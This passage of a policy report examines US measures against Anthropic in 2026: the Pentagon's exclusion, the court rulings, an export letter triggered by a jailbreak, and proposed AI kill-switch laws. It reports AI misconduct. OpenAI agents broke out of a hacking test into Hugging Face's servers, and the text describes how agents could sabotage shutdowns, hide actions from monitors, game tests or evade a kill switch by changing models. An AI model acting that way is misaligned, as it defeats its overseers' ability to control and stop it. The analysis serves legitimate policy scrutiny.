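Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. Lin heard the challenge to the section 3252 designation, and on 26 March she suspended that designation and both directives. She found that Anthropic would probably succeed in proving that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it for its public criticism. She wrote that the record "strongly suggests" the stated reasons were "pretextual" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). On 27 August, after the government had submitted its full record, she ruled for Anthropic on the retaliation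 claim and most of the others.

To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech, not just that it could have. This is almost the same as the test for pretext, which is whether an official would have acted for the stated reason alone.

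Lin relied heavily on timing and tone. The two limits had been in the contract for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had called them a security risk. Hegseth first raised the designation after newspapers had reported the dispute, and he announced it the day after Amodei's public refusal, complaining of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael e-mailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity, and Lin could not see why they would do this with a company they suspected of sabotage.

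The government argued that Anthropic could secretly change its models. Lin concluded that if Anthropic could tamper with a model whatever contract it had signed, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have made it a safer supplier. The government therefore could not consistently have defended its continued negotiations by saying that a deal would remove the danger.

She also held that Anthropic had a right to be heard before the government acted, that the company did not fit the definition in section 3252, and that the Pentagon had broken the required procedure. The record did not describe any less intrusive measure that officials had considered. An obvious one was to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic agreed the Pentagon could do. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president's directive violated the separation of powers.

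### The ruling in Washington

The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit heard the challenge under the 2018 act and in April declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

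According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because national security was involved. The majority found that the 2018 act does not require a hostile motive, because it refers to "any person". It also thought that the way Anthropic trained Claude could restrict military operations even if the company never touched the model after delivery. The judges accepted that the Pentagon had not followed the required procedure but called the error harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

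Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the 2018 act as requiring malicious intent too. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The two rulings are legally compatible because they interpret different statutes, but their factual findings are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive. The appeals court found that the company's refusal of a contract term had prompted the designation and that its advocacy had nothing to do with it.

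The courts also drew different conclusions from two incidents. In the first, Claude refused to answer some questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The appeals court treated this as evidence that the model might fail in an operation, with possible loss of life. Lin noted that the researchers were using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. In the second, the executive asked about a military operation. Steptoe summarises the government's evidence as showing that Anthropic thought the operation would violate its terms. Lin found nothing in the record to explain the executive's concern, and no one disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

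The appeals court was right to take unreliability seriously, because a commander needs to know whether a model will refuse an order. But the designation applies only to Anthropic, even though the danger the court described comes from black-box models in general. If refusals were the main concern, the Pentagon could have required every supplier's models to pass the same refusal test.

According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department accepted that the Pentagon could tell contractors not to use Claude without relying on the section 3252 designation. A contract clause would therefore have served the military purpose without calling the company a possible saboteur. This weakens what is probably the best argument for a formal designation, which is that the Pentagon had to remove Claude from its contractors' work as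 well as its own and could not do so just by ending its direct purchases.

### A designation that one court blocked and another upheld

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under presidents of both parties, supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their description of the process as "conclusion first and justification later". On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's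 Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

For now, Lin's permanent injunction blocks the designation under section 3252, but the designation under the 2018 act remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* therefore advises contractors to keep treating the exclusion as binding. The California ruling may have protected Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies and unrelated businesses, but the Pentagon needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out of its contracts.

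The ban in Hegseth's post was overbroad, since the government's own lawyer knew of no statute that allowed it. Whether the stated fear of sabotage was a pretext is still disputed. Lin's evidence that it was seems stronger to an outsider, because officials who really feared sabotage would be unlikely to publish the punishment before assessing the risk. But she and the appeals court reached different answers on much the same record, and the appeals court may still change its answer.

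The statute's own scope may also be creeping. National Law Review points out that the appeals court's reading could turn a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers into one used against domestic companies that restrict their products. Government lawyers similarly extended the 2001 authorisation to "associated forces". The statute's words "any person" give the court's reading more support than the 2001 text gave that extension. But nobody has shown that Congress meant to cover a supplier who openly refuses a contract term.

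### The letter of 12 June

The second measure named the products Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are built on the same underlying model. That model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected organisations. Fable was the public version, with safeguards to block access to the model's most dangerous skills.

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The company said it had to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 remained available.

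The government has not published the legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) writes that the department most likely used the Export Administration Regulations, which control exports of sensitive goods and technology. Two features of these rules explain how a letter about exports could affect people in California.

Under the *deemed-export rule*, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as an export, even inside the United States. If an engineer in San Francisco shows a controlled design to a French colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to France. With an *"is informed" letter*, the department can immediately require a particular company to get a licence for a particular export, without first publishing a draft rule or waiting for comments. It had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

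The combination lets officials act quickly and single out one company. They can restrict a product by its users' nationality within an afternoon, before anyone outside the department has examined the reasons.

### What counts as exporting a model?

Whether the department had the authority depends on what it meant to control. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities.

The department could have controlled the model weights. They are the clearest example of technology that a company might export, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on the weights would have affected foreign employees but not ordinary users. It might also have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

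The department could have controlled dangerous answers. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and software for cyberattacks can be such an item. If Fable explained to a foreign user how to build such software, Anthropic would arguably have exported that information. This approach comes closest to targeting a capability. Harmless answers would have remained legal, and whether the model had to go offline would have depended on how well Anthropic's filters worked.

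Anthropic described the order as covering any access by foreigners to the running models. This third version is the hardest to defend, because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not adequately cover it. To ban all access, the department would have had to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate harmless answers from dangerous ones.

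If the department relied on the third version, the letter is an example of function creep, because the department would have turned a system for controlling exports into a licensing system for online services while Congress was still debating the change. Rozenshtein believes this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Without the letter, it is impossible to tell which version the department relied on.

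### From nationality to a global shutdown

Anthropic could not reliably determine its users' nationalities, so the only certain way to exclude every foreigner was to exclude all users. An internet address may reveal roughly where someone is, but not their citizenship, and the order applied to a Canadian student in Boston as much as to a user in Beijing.

Anthropic made this choice itself, and the letter allowed Americans to keep using the models. But a company that receives a national security order on a Friday evening cannot safely guess which of its users are American. Officials who regulate technology should have anticipated this problem, or at least asked about it.

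Nationality was also a poor way to identify the danger, and relying on it made the order both too broad and too narrow for its apparent purpose. A British hospital that used Fable to summarise letters lost the service. But if the safeguards really had a serious flaw, an American criminal could exploit it as easily as a foreign one, and the order still allowed him access. An instruction to withdraw Fable until Anthropic had repaired the flaw would have made more sense and affected American users just as much.

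### Two accounts of the flaw

Both sides agree that someone had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's view.

| | Government's case, as Sacks described it | Anthropic's case |
|---|---|---|
| Who found it | A "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides, reportedly Amazon | A tester |
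| What it made possible | The "operability of a cyber weapon" | The discovery of a handful of minor vulnerabilities |
| How general it was | Serious enough to fix at once or withdraw the model | A narrow bypass that left the other safeguards working |
| What happened before the letter | Officials asked for a repair or a withdrawal, and Anthropic refused | The letter gave no specific details, and the order rested on a "misunderstanding" |

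Anthropic added that the government had known about the vulnerabilities before Fable's release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because "narrow" describes how many safeguards a jailbreak defeats, while "grave" describes what someone can do with it. A bypass that works for only one kind of request could still be serious if that request produces a working weapon. If Amazon was the tester, it had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. But Amazon has not published its findings, and neither side has released enough evidence for an outsider to repeat the test.

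Some evidence supports the claim that Anthropic refused a request. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted calls to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Only Sacks' account supports the separate accusation that Anthropic refused to repair the model.

Anthropic had also made the government's fears easier to believe by describing Mythos, when it introduced the model, as too dangerous for a broad release. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, thought the company had only itself to blame for describing its product "as a munition in every press release". His criticism of the publicity is fair, but it does not show that the safeguards had failed.

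### Did other developers face the same rule?

If the measures targeted a capability, they should have applied to every model that had it. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills. Anthropic claimed that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt" new releases by all leading developers. The company may be exaggerating, but the government did not publish its standard, which could have answered the claim.

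The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which weakens the claim that officials worried about only one company. However, a developer can refuse a request, as Anthropic apparently had, whereas ignoring an export-control order can bring penalties. Settling whether the government treated the two companies alike would require comparing the evidence it had about each model and finding out what it would have done if OpenAI had refused.

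The evidence of pretext is weaker for the letter than for the designation. Unlike the designation, the letter followed a specific technical report from a company that both sides trusted. Hegseth welcomed the order, writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and critics saw the order as another attempt to punish the company. But Hegseth runs a different department, so his approval does not prove why the Commerce Department acted. The public evidence does not settle the motive. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who has criticised the administration's treatment of Anthropic, told his followers he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" or "extreme national-security hawkery".

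### How access came back

In the last full week of June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies. The more dangerous of the two models came back first, but only for organisations the government had approved. A list of approved users is much easier to enforce than a rule about nationality, and it resembles Anthropic's original plan to give Mythos to selected partners.

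The controls on both models ended on 30 June, eighteen days after the letter. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. He did not say whether the company had fixed the flaw that started the dispute.

Anthropic announced at the same time that it would let federal authorities test its most capable models before release and assign research teams to work on the government's concerns. It would also work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. The scale could prevent another argument like the one in June, when the two sides disagreed over whether a problem was "grave" or "narrow".

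Anthropic presented these steps as voluntary, and the government has not published any document that makes them conditions for lifting the restrictions. The distinction may have mattered little to Anthropic, which was preparing to go public while its two best models were offline. The letter concerned one flaw in two models, but the commitments also cover future models. They were ordinary cooperation if Anthropic offered them freely, but if officials demanded them in return for access, the mandate grew in a private negotiation that no court or committee could examine. Bove describes the result as an "uneasy truce", with a continuing risk that the government could switch off Anthropic's models again whenever it sees fit.

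### Plausible authority, missing standards

Rozenshtein had filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon's designation, which he calls legally dubious, but he found the legal framework for the June letter at least plausible on its face. His main objection was that the letter was "standardless". Nothing public established how dangerous a model had to be before the department could act, what a developer had to do to get the restriction lifted, or how long the letter would stay in effect. Anthropic could negotiate, but it had no defined process for having an independent person check the evidence against a rule.

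This matters even if the government was right about Fable. If the jailbreak did make a cyber weapon available to anyone with a subscription, the department would have been justified in issuing a fast order without a month of public comment. But it could still have stated its finding, given the order an end date and let a judge see the classified evidence within a few days. The FBI did something similar when it told a court which malware it wanted to delete and accepted a fourteen-day limit on each warrant.

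Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the rules for any such licensing system, and the AI Kill Switch Act is one proposal for a shutdown power. A few days before the letter arrived, Amodei had himself called for the government to have the power to stop the release of dangerous frontier models, but only after a third party had assessed the model and the government had found that it posed "unacceptable risks". He also said the law would have to protect developers against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

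Critics could accuse Anthropic of supporting such a power until somebody used it. The company replied that it had asked for a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts, which the letter was not. That reply is consistent with Amodei's essay, but his proposal would not have settled the June dispute by itself. The government already had an outside assessment from a partner that Sacks said both sides trusted. Anthropic accepted that the tester had found something but disputed how much it mattered. For the power Amodei proposed to work in such a case, the law would have to define an unacceptable risk before the test and name someone other than the developer or the department to decide whether the result meets that definition.

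## How far would the proposed US shutdown laws reach?

The letter that took Anthropic's two newest models offline in June 2026 had no published standard and no end date. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would create a legal framework for such shutdowns.

In its announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. Lieu promised a clear authority and process instead. The bill specifies who may give an order, what must happen first and how the company can object. But some of its clauses are much looser than the announcement suggests, and it might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which its sponsors cite as a reason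 to pass it.

### A duty to build a switch and a power to use it

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue a rule requiring large AI companies to have the technical ability to stop *inference* (the calculations a trained model runs to produce its answers), cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut a system down completely. The companies would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it.

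When writing the rule, the Secretary must consider a graduated set of measures, from slowing a system down or disabling one of its capabilities to suspending it or shutting it off. Another option is moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The bill's other main part is an emergency power. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary may order the company to take "proportionate" action if the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred. The company must preserve the model weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has obeyed, which officials then verify through an audit or inspection. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the company would operate the switch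 itself and that Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers.

The graduated measures appear only in the clause about what companies must be able to do. The clause on emergency orders requires proportionality but does not mention the milder steps or critical infrastructure. A Secretary who went straight to a full shutdown would have to defend it as proportionate, but would not have to record why slowing the system would not be enough. Section 3252, which the Pentagon used against Anthropic, does require a written finding of that kind.

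### Definitions that change every year

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company only if the company operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to others through an interface or hosted service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

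A threshold in dollars is simple, but cloud prices change, and the bill does not specify whether the price on the day of training or the day of the incident counts. If the incident date counts, a model could fall outside the law because computing became cheaper, while remaining just as dangerous. The bill also leaves open whether the cost of a fine-tuned model includes the cost of training the original. A distilled model could have learned the same dangerous skill as a larger model but cost far too little to qualify.

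These figures, including the $500 million threshold, might not last long, because the bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The factors to consider include the burden on small businesses, the capabilities of the technology, how companies make model weights available, and anything else the Secretary finds relevant.

This flexibility makes sense because a threshold chosen in 2026 may be useless by 2028. Rulemaking is also more open than the process by which the executive extended the 2001 authorisation to "associated forces", because agencies normally publish a draft, take comments and defend the result in court. But the same official would hold the shutdown power and decide each year which companies it covers. A minimum threshold that only Congress could lower would limit that discretion while keeping most of the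 flexibility.

### Triggers that need no harm

Only Congress can change the definition of a covered incident, unlike the definitions of company and technology. An event can meet the definition in any of four ways, but only if it occurs outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". In red-teaming, testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses.

| Covered incident | Harm required | A borderline case |
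|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it | None | An employee ignores the instruction |
| Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend | Ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage | A trading agent makes a very bad bet |
| The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None | An agent deletes a log file to free up space |
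| A loss-of-control scenario | None | A coding agent alters a test so that a faulty program passes |

The last alternative is the widest, covering any system that pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The bill gives serious examples, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains unauthorised access to its weights, but it introduces them with "including", so they do not limit the definition. A coding agent that alters a test instead of fixing the program is also pursuing a goal nobody intended. This is an ordinary failure, but read literally, the bill would let the Secretary treat it as a loss of control.

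Misuse by a person could count too. The bill mentions operators and users separately, so a goal apparently does not qualify as intended just because a user intends it. If a customer tricks a model into writing malware, the customer intended that result, but neither the developer nor the operator did.

The sponsors were right not to make officials wait for deaths. A system that hides its actions from its monitors may be about to do great damage, and an order issued after the damage is not much use. But the bill could have required a credible risk of serious harm. Brad Carson, who heads a group that supports the bill, describes it as a power to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The clause on emergency orders has no such test. Officials can issue an order only after something has happened, however great the risk, but what happened can be trivial.

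This makes the power awkward to use in a case like Anthropic's. In June the government was concerned about a jailbreak that a tester had found. If the tester's work counted as structured testing, there would have been no covered incident, and the Secretary would have had to wait until somebody misused the flaw outside a test. The Commerce Department could still have sent its export letter, because the bill doesn't change its power to do so.

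### Users whom the Secretary identifies

Companies would also need to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that they or the Secretary identify as posing a risk of a covered incident or of "a violation of law or the terms of service". An emergency order can include such suspensions.

This clause lets the target move from an AI system to the people who use it, much as the invented police unit went from a server to its operator's accounts. The violation does not have to be serious. It could be a breach of copyright law, or of terms of service that forbid sharing a password. The company writes those terms and can change them. The Secretary only has to identify a risk of a violation, not show that one has taken place.

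An emergency order still requires a covered incident and must be proportionate to it, so a court might well remove users who had nothing to do with the incident from the order. But a court would act only if asked, and the bill gives the right of appeal only to the company, which may see little point in a lawsuit over a few customers. A suspended user gets a notice, if practicable, but would need some other legal basis to challenge the order.

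Suspensions could also happen without an order. The bill requires companies to be able to suspend whomever the Secretary identifies, but it is unclear whether a request alone obliges them to do so. The better reading is that only an order binds them. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may comply with a request anyway, leaving no determination to examine, no report to Congress and nothing to appeal. The government had already made an informal request of this kind to OpenAI about GPT-5.6.

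### One order from the first hour to the court

Suppose AI agents at three customer companies switch off the software that records their actions. The Secretary determines that this is a loss-of-control scenario and orders the developer to withdraw the model from everyone. The developer learned of the incidents the same day and believes suspending the three accounts would be enough.

| Time after the order | What happens | Who can examine the reasons |
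|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The Secretary issues the order after consulting the other two officials | Only the executive |
| First hours | The developer withdraws the model, preserves the records, notifies customers and confirms | Nobody. Auditors check only that the developer obeyed |
| Hour 48 | The deadline for asking the Secretary to reconsider passes. The model stays off | The Secretary |
| Day 7 | The Secretary's five days to answer a last-minute petition end. Silence counts as a refusal | The Secretary |
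| Day 15 | The developer's incident report is due | The Secretary |
| Day 60 | The deadline for going to the D.C. Circuit passes | The court, if the developer has filed |
| Day 207 | The court rules, if the developer filed on day 7 and the case took as long as Anthropic's | Three judges |

The last row assumes 200 days in court, the time between Anthropic's challenge on 9 March and the D.C. Circuit's ruling on 25 September. The judges could suspend an order before ruling, but they declined to do so for Anthropic. The bill doesn't require expedited review or specify how closely the judges must examine the Secretary's finding. In the Anthropic case they asked only whether the decision was reasonable, and they might well do the same under the bill.

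A petition does not stay the order, which makes sense because otherwise any developer could keep a dangerous system running by filing one. The deadlines are harder to defend. The Secretary can refuse the petition eight days before the developer's own account of the incident is due, and can do so by staying silent, which leaves judges without any reasons to review. Nothing in the text stops the developer from going straight to court instead, but judges often prefer an agency to finish its own review first.

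Few companies would risk disobeying. A developer that earned $500 million a year from the model would lose about $284 million by day 207 of a shutdown. If it ignored the order for as long, the fines could reach $4.1 billion, at up to $20 million a day. Fines for other violations are up to $2 million a day. The Secretary must give a company notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing these fines, but the company can't insist on a hearing before it takes its product offline.

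### An order without a last day

The bill sets no expiry date for an emergency order and does not require it to be lifted once the danger has passed. Both deadlines for objecting run from the day of the order. If the developer repaired the fault on day 90, it would have no procedure for getting its model back and would have to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June.

The Secretary must report to Congress on the determination, the actions ordered and the company concerned. The report is required "upon an order", but the text sets no deadline in days and requires no second report on whether the order is still necessary. Nonpublic information that companies submit is exempt from freedom of information laws. The exemption is reasonable because an incident report could teach other people how to repeat the incident, but it also means that customers and competitors may never find out why a model became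 unavailable.

### Would the bill have covered the July break-in?

Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test of their hacking skills. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so the drafters probably did not have it in mind. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover such an incident, because the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

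The exclusion for testing has a sensible purpose. Testers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour, and companies might test less if every success counted as a covered incident. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", and an agent on Hugging Face's servers had clearly left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the agents were still trying to pass the test. Hugging Face had never agreed to take part, so it would be odd to treat an attack on it as testing. The drafters could resolve this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system acts on equipment whose owner has not consented.

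The main model was unreleased, which causes a different problem. The bill covers a company only if it offers the technology to others, and of the two models behind the attack, OpenAI sells only GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI qualifies because of GPT-5.6 Sol, the Secretary could argue that an order may also cover its other expensive models, since the definition of covered technology depends on computing cost and does not require a release. On that reading, an order could reach all the attackers, even though GPT-5.6 Sol was behind only one in twenty of them. A company that trained a powerful model purely for its own use would remain outside the law.

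The revenue test creates another gap. The sponsors probably meant to count a company's whole AI business, but the definition refers to revenue from "such technology". If that means each model's revenue counts separately, a new model would be exempt for the rest of the year in which it appears, when its developer knows least about how it behaves in use. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, came out in 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025.

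Even with a generous reading of all three definitions, an order would have come too late. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own model until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. Until somebody made that connection, Homeland Security would not have known which company to send the order to. The 15-day reporting period would then have run until 4 August.

If officials had known everything on 11 July, the power to suspend a "use pattern" would have let them stop the ExploitGym runs without naming a model or any of the agents. But the order would have bound only OpenAI, so it could not have removed the agents from the application they had taken over at Modal.

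### Critics and sponsors

Frazier and his co-author Lisa Klaassen point to uncertainties about kill switches, of which the AI Kill Switch Act clearly settles only who decides. The Act lets the Secretary choose what to shut off, subject to proportionality. Its definition of loss of control could justify an order against almost any large developer at almost any time.

This breadth matters most to people who fear that officials will use the power against a company they dislike. The bill offers some protection, because an order must be based on something that happened in or to an AI system. The Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic had been hostile "through the press" would not be grounds for one. But if most large developers have a minor loss of control every week, an official can choose which developer to act against. The bill does not require the Secretary to treat similar incidents alike or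 to explain why one company received an order and another did not.

The sponsors reply that having no switch at all is the greater danger. Their announcement quotes Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, who argues that no law guarantees that the biggest developers can shut down their own systems. That is a good argument for requiring them to build a switch, the less controversial half of the bill. The announcement also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The question was about having the capability, so the result is weak evidence that voters want the Secretary to decide when companies must use it.

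Other critics doubt that a shutdown switch would be reliable or safe. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A switch that depended on those passwords would fail when people needed it. An opinion article in CyberScoop also warns that the problem will not be simple to fix. Even a reliable switch is a risk, because anyone who steals the right login can use it. If hospitals and power companies come to depend on a model, a hostile state might gain more from turning it off than from stealing it.

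The bill reduces this danger somewhat by leaving each company with its own switch, so an attacker could not turn off every developer's models by breaking into Homeland Security. But an attacker might forge an order. The bill does not specify how a company should verify an order, although the Secretary could address this in the voluntary shutdown standards that the bill requires within 180 days.

IT Brew asks why an agent that can escape its limits could not also turn off a kill switch. Under the bill, such sabotage would count as a covered incident. The Secretary could then order the company to shut the system down, but the company would already have tried that. It would need a second method that the agent could not reach, such as cutting the power, but the bill does not expressly require one.

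An agent could also survive the loss of its model. In *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that the program connecting a model to its tools may have only 20 to 30 lines of code and can run anywhere. If one company cuts it off, the program can send its requests to another company's model, and then to a Chinese one. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to stop the agent. Less certain measures could still help, because an agent that has to switch to a weaker model may no longer be able to do what made it dangerous, and a delay of a few hours can be valuable. But his example shows a limit of the bill. The Secretary can give an order only to the company "at issue" in an incident, so each time an agent changed suppliers, the Secretary would need to make a new determination, and suppliers abroad might ignore it.

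Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, argues for the bill on commercial grounds. He says developers who can monitor and stop their agents will win customers their competitors cannot. If he is right, many companies will build good shutdown switches without a law. The bill would then matter mainly for the companies that don't, and when the developer and the government disagree about whether to use the switch during an incident.

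### Four other approaches

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the model's developer decide when to use it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Leaving the decision to the developer removes the risk that a government could misuse the power, but the developer loses money when it presses the button and may misjudge the danger. In June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's on-call responders advised colleagues that they did not need to stop a suspicious test run.

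On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it. He feared that an open-ended requirement would affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay. The House bill's thresholds address part of Paul's concern by excluding small developers, but they could still cover a large software company that built someone else's frontier model into its hospital products.

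The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, proposed by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, aims to set national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous AI agents inside government and corporate networks (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026). The organisation that runs a network could stop an agent without knowing who developed it. If an operator lost track of an agent and it broke into another network, the standards would help only if that network's owner followed them too.

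The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. It would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence could order potentially dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or "rendered inoperative". The department would therefore not have to wait for an incident. The House version defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed bill. Nobody could train or modify such systems until the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. This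 pause would have no end date, so a government that opposed AI could prolong it by leaving posts vacant.

Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were working on a separate bill in September. Semafor reported that it was the only option with a chance in the Senate before 2027. The senators had not released the text, but Cruz described its subject as catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", so it may not include a general shutdown power.

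### Where the bills stood at the end of 2026

| Bill | Who could decide on a shutdown | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | The Secretary of Homeland Security, or the company itself | In the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Presumably whoever runs the network | Introduced in the House by 21 September |
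| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538 and S. 5493 | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | In committee in both chambers after its introduction in late September |

None of these bills had a reported floor vote by late November. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that Congress could pass his in the *lame-duck session*, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast, the deadline is 3 January 2027. Any bill that Congress has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

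Lieu may have a better chance in the new House, which the Democrats will control and where he will hold his party's fourth-highest post. Support in the Senate is less certain because some Republicans there oppose kill-switch bills, and the president's signature is also less certain. The Standard notes that Executive Order 14409 rejects "overly burdensome" regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before a company releases a new model. The administration could accept an emergency power to stop a model after an incident without contradicting the order, because such a power is not a licence. But it might prefer the export letter, which has fewer conditions.

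Members of Congress also disagree about whether federal AI law should replace state law. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since outlined a version that would keep more protective state laws. Lieu also wants federal standards to be a minimum, and his AI Kill Switch Act contains no clause barring states from creating their own shutdown powers.

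## What limits do shutdown powers in the EU, the UK and California carry?

The EU's AI Act, which was already law while the American bills were in committee, lets the European Commission take an AI model off the EU market. The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026. In the UK, a backbench MP has proposed letting ministers order data centres to shut down, but the government has not adopted his clause. California has only a set of recommendations, which Governor Gavin Newsom released in November 2026.

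### The Commission's power to withdraw a model

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A *general-purpose model* can do many tasks, and other companies build products on it. A *system* is closer to a finished product, such as a program that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first. The Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose models through its AI Office, and national authorities supervise most systems.

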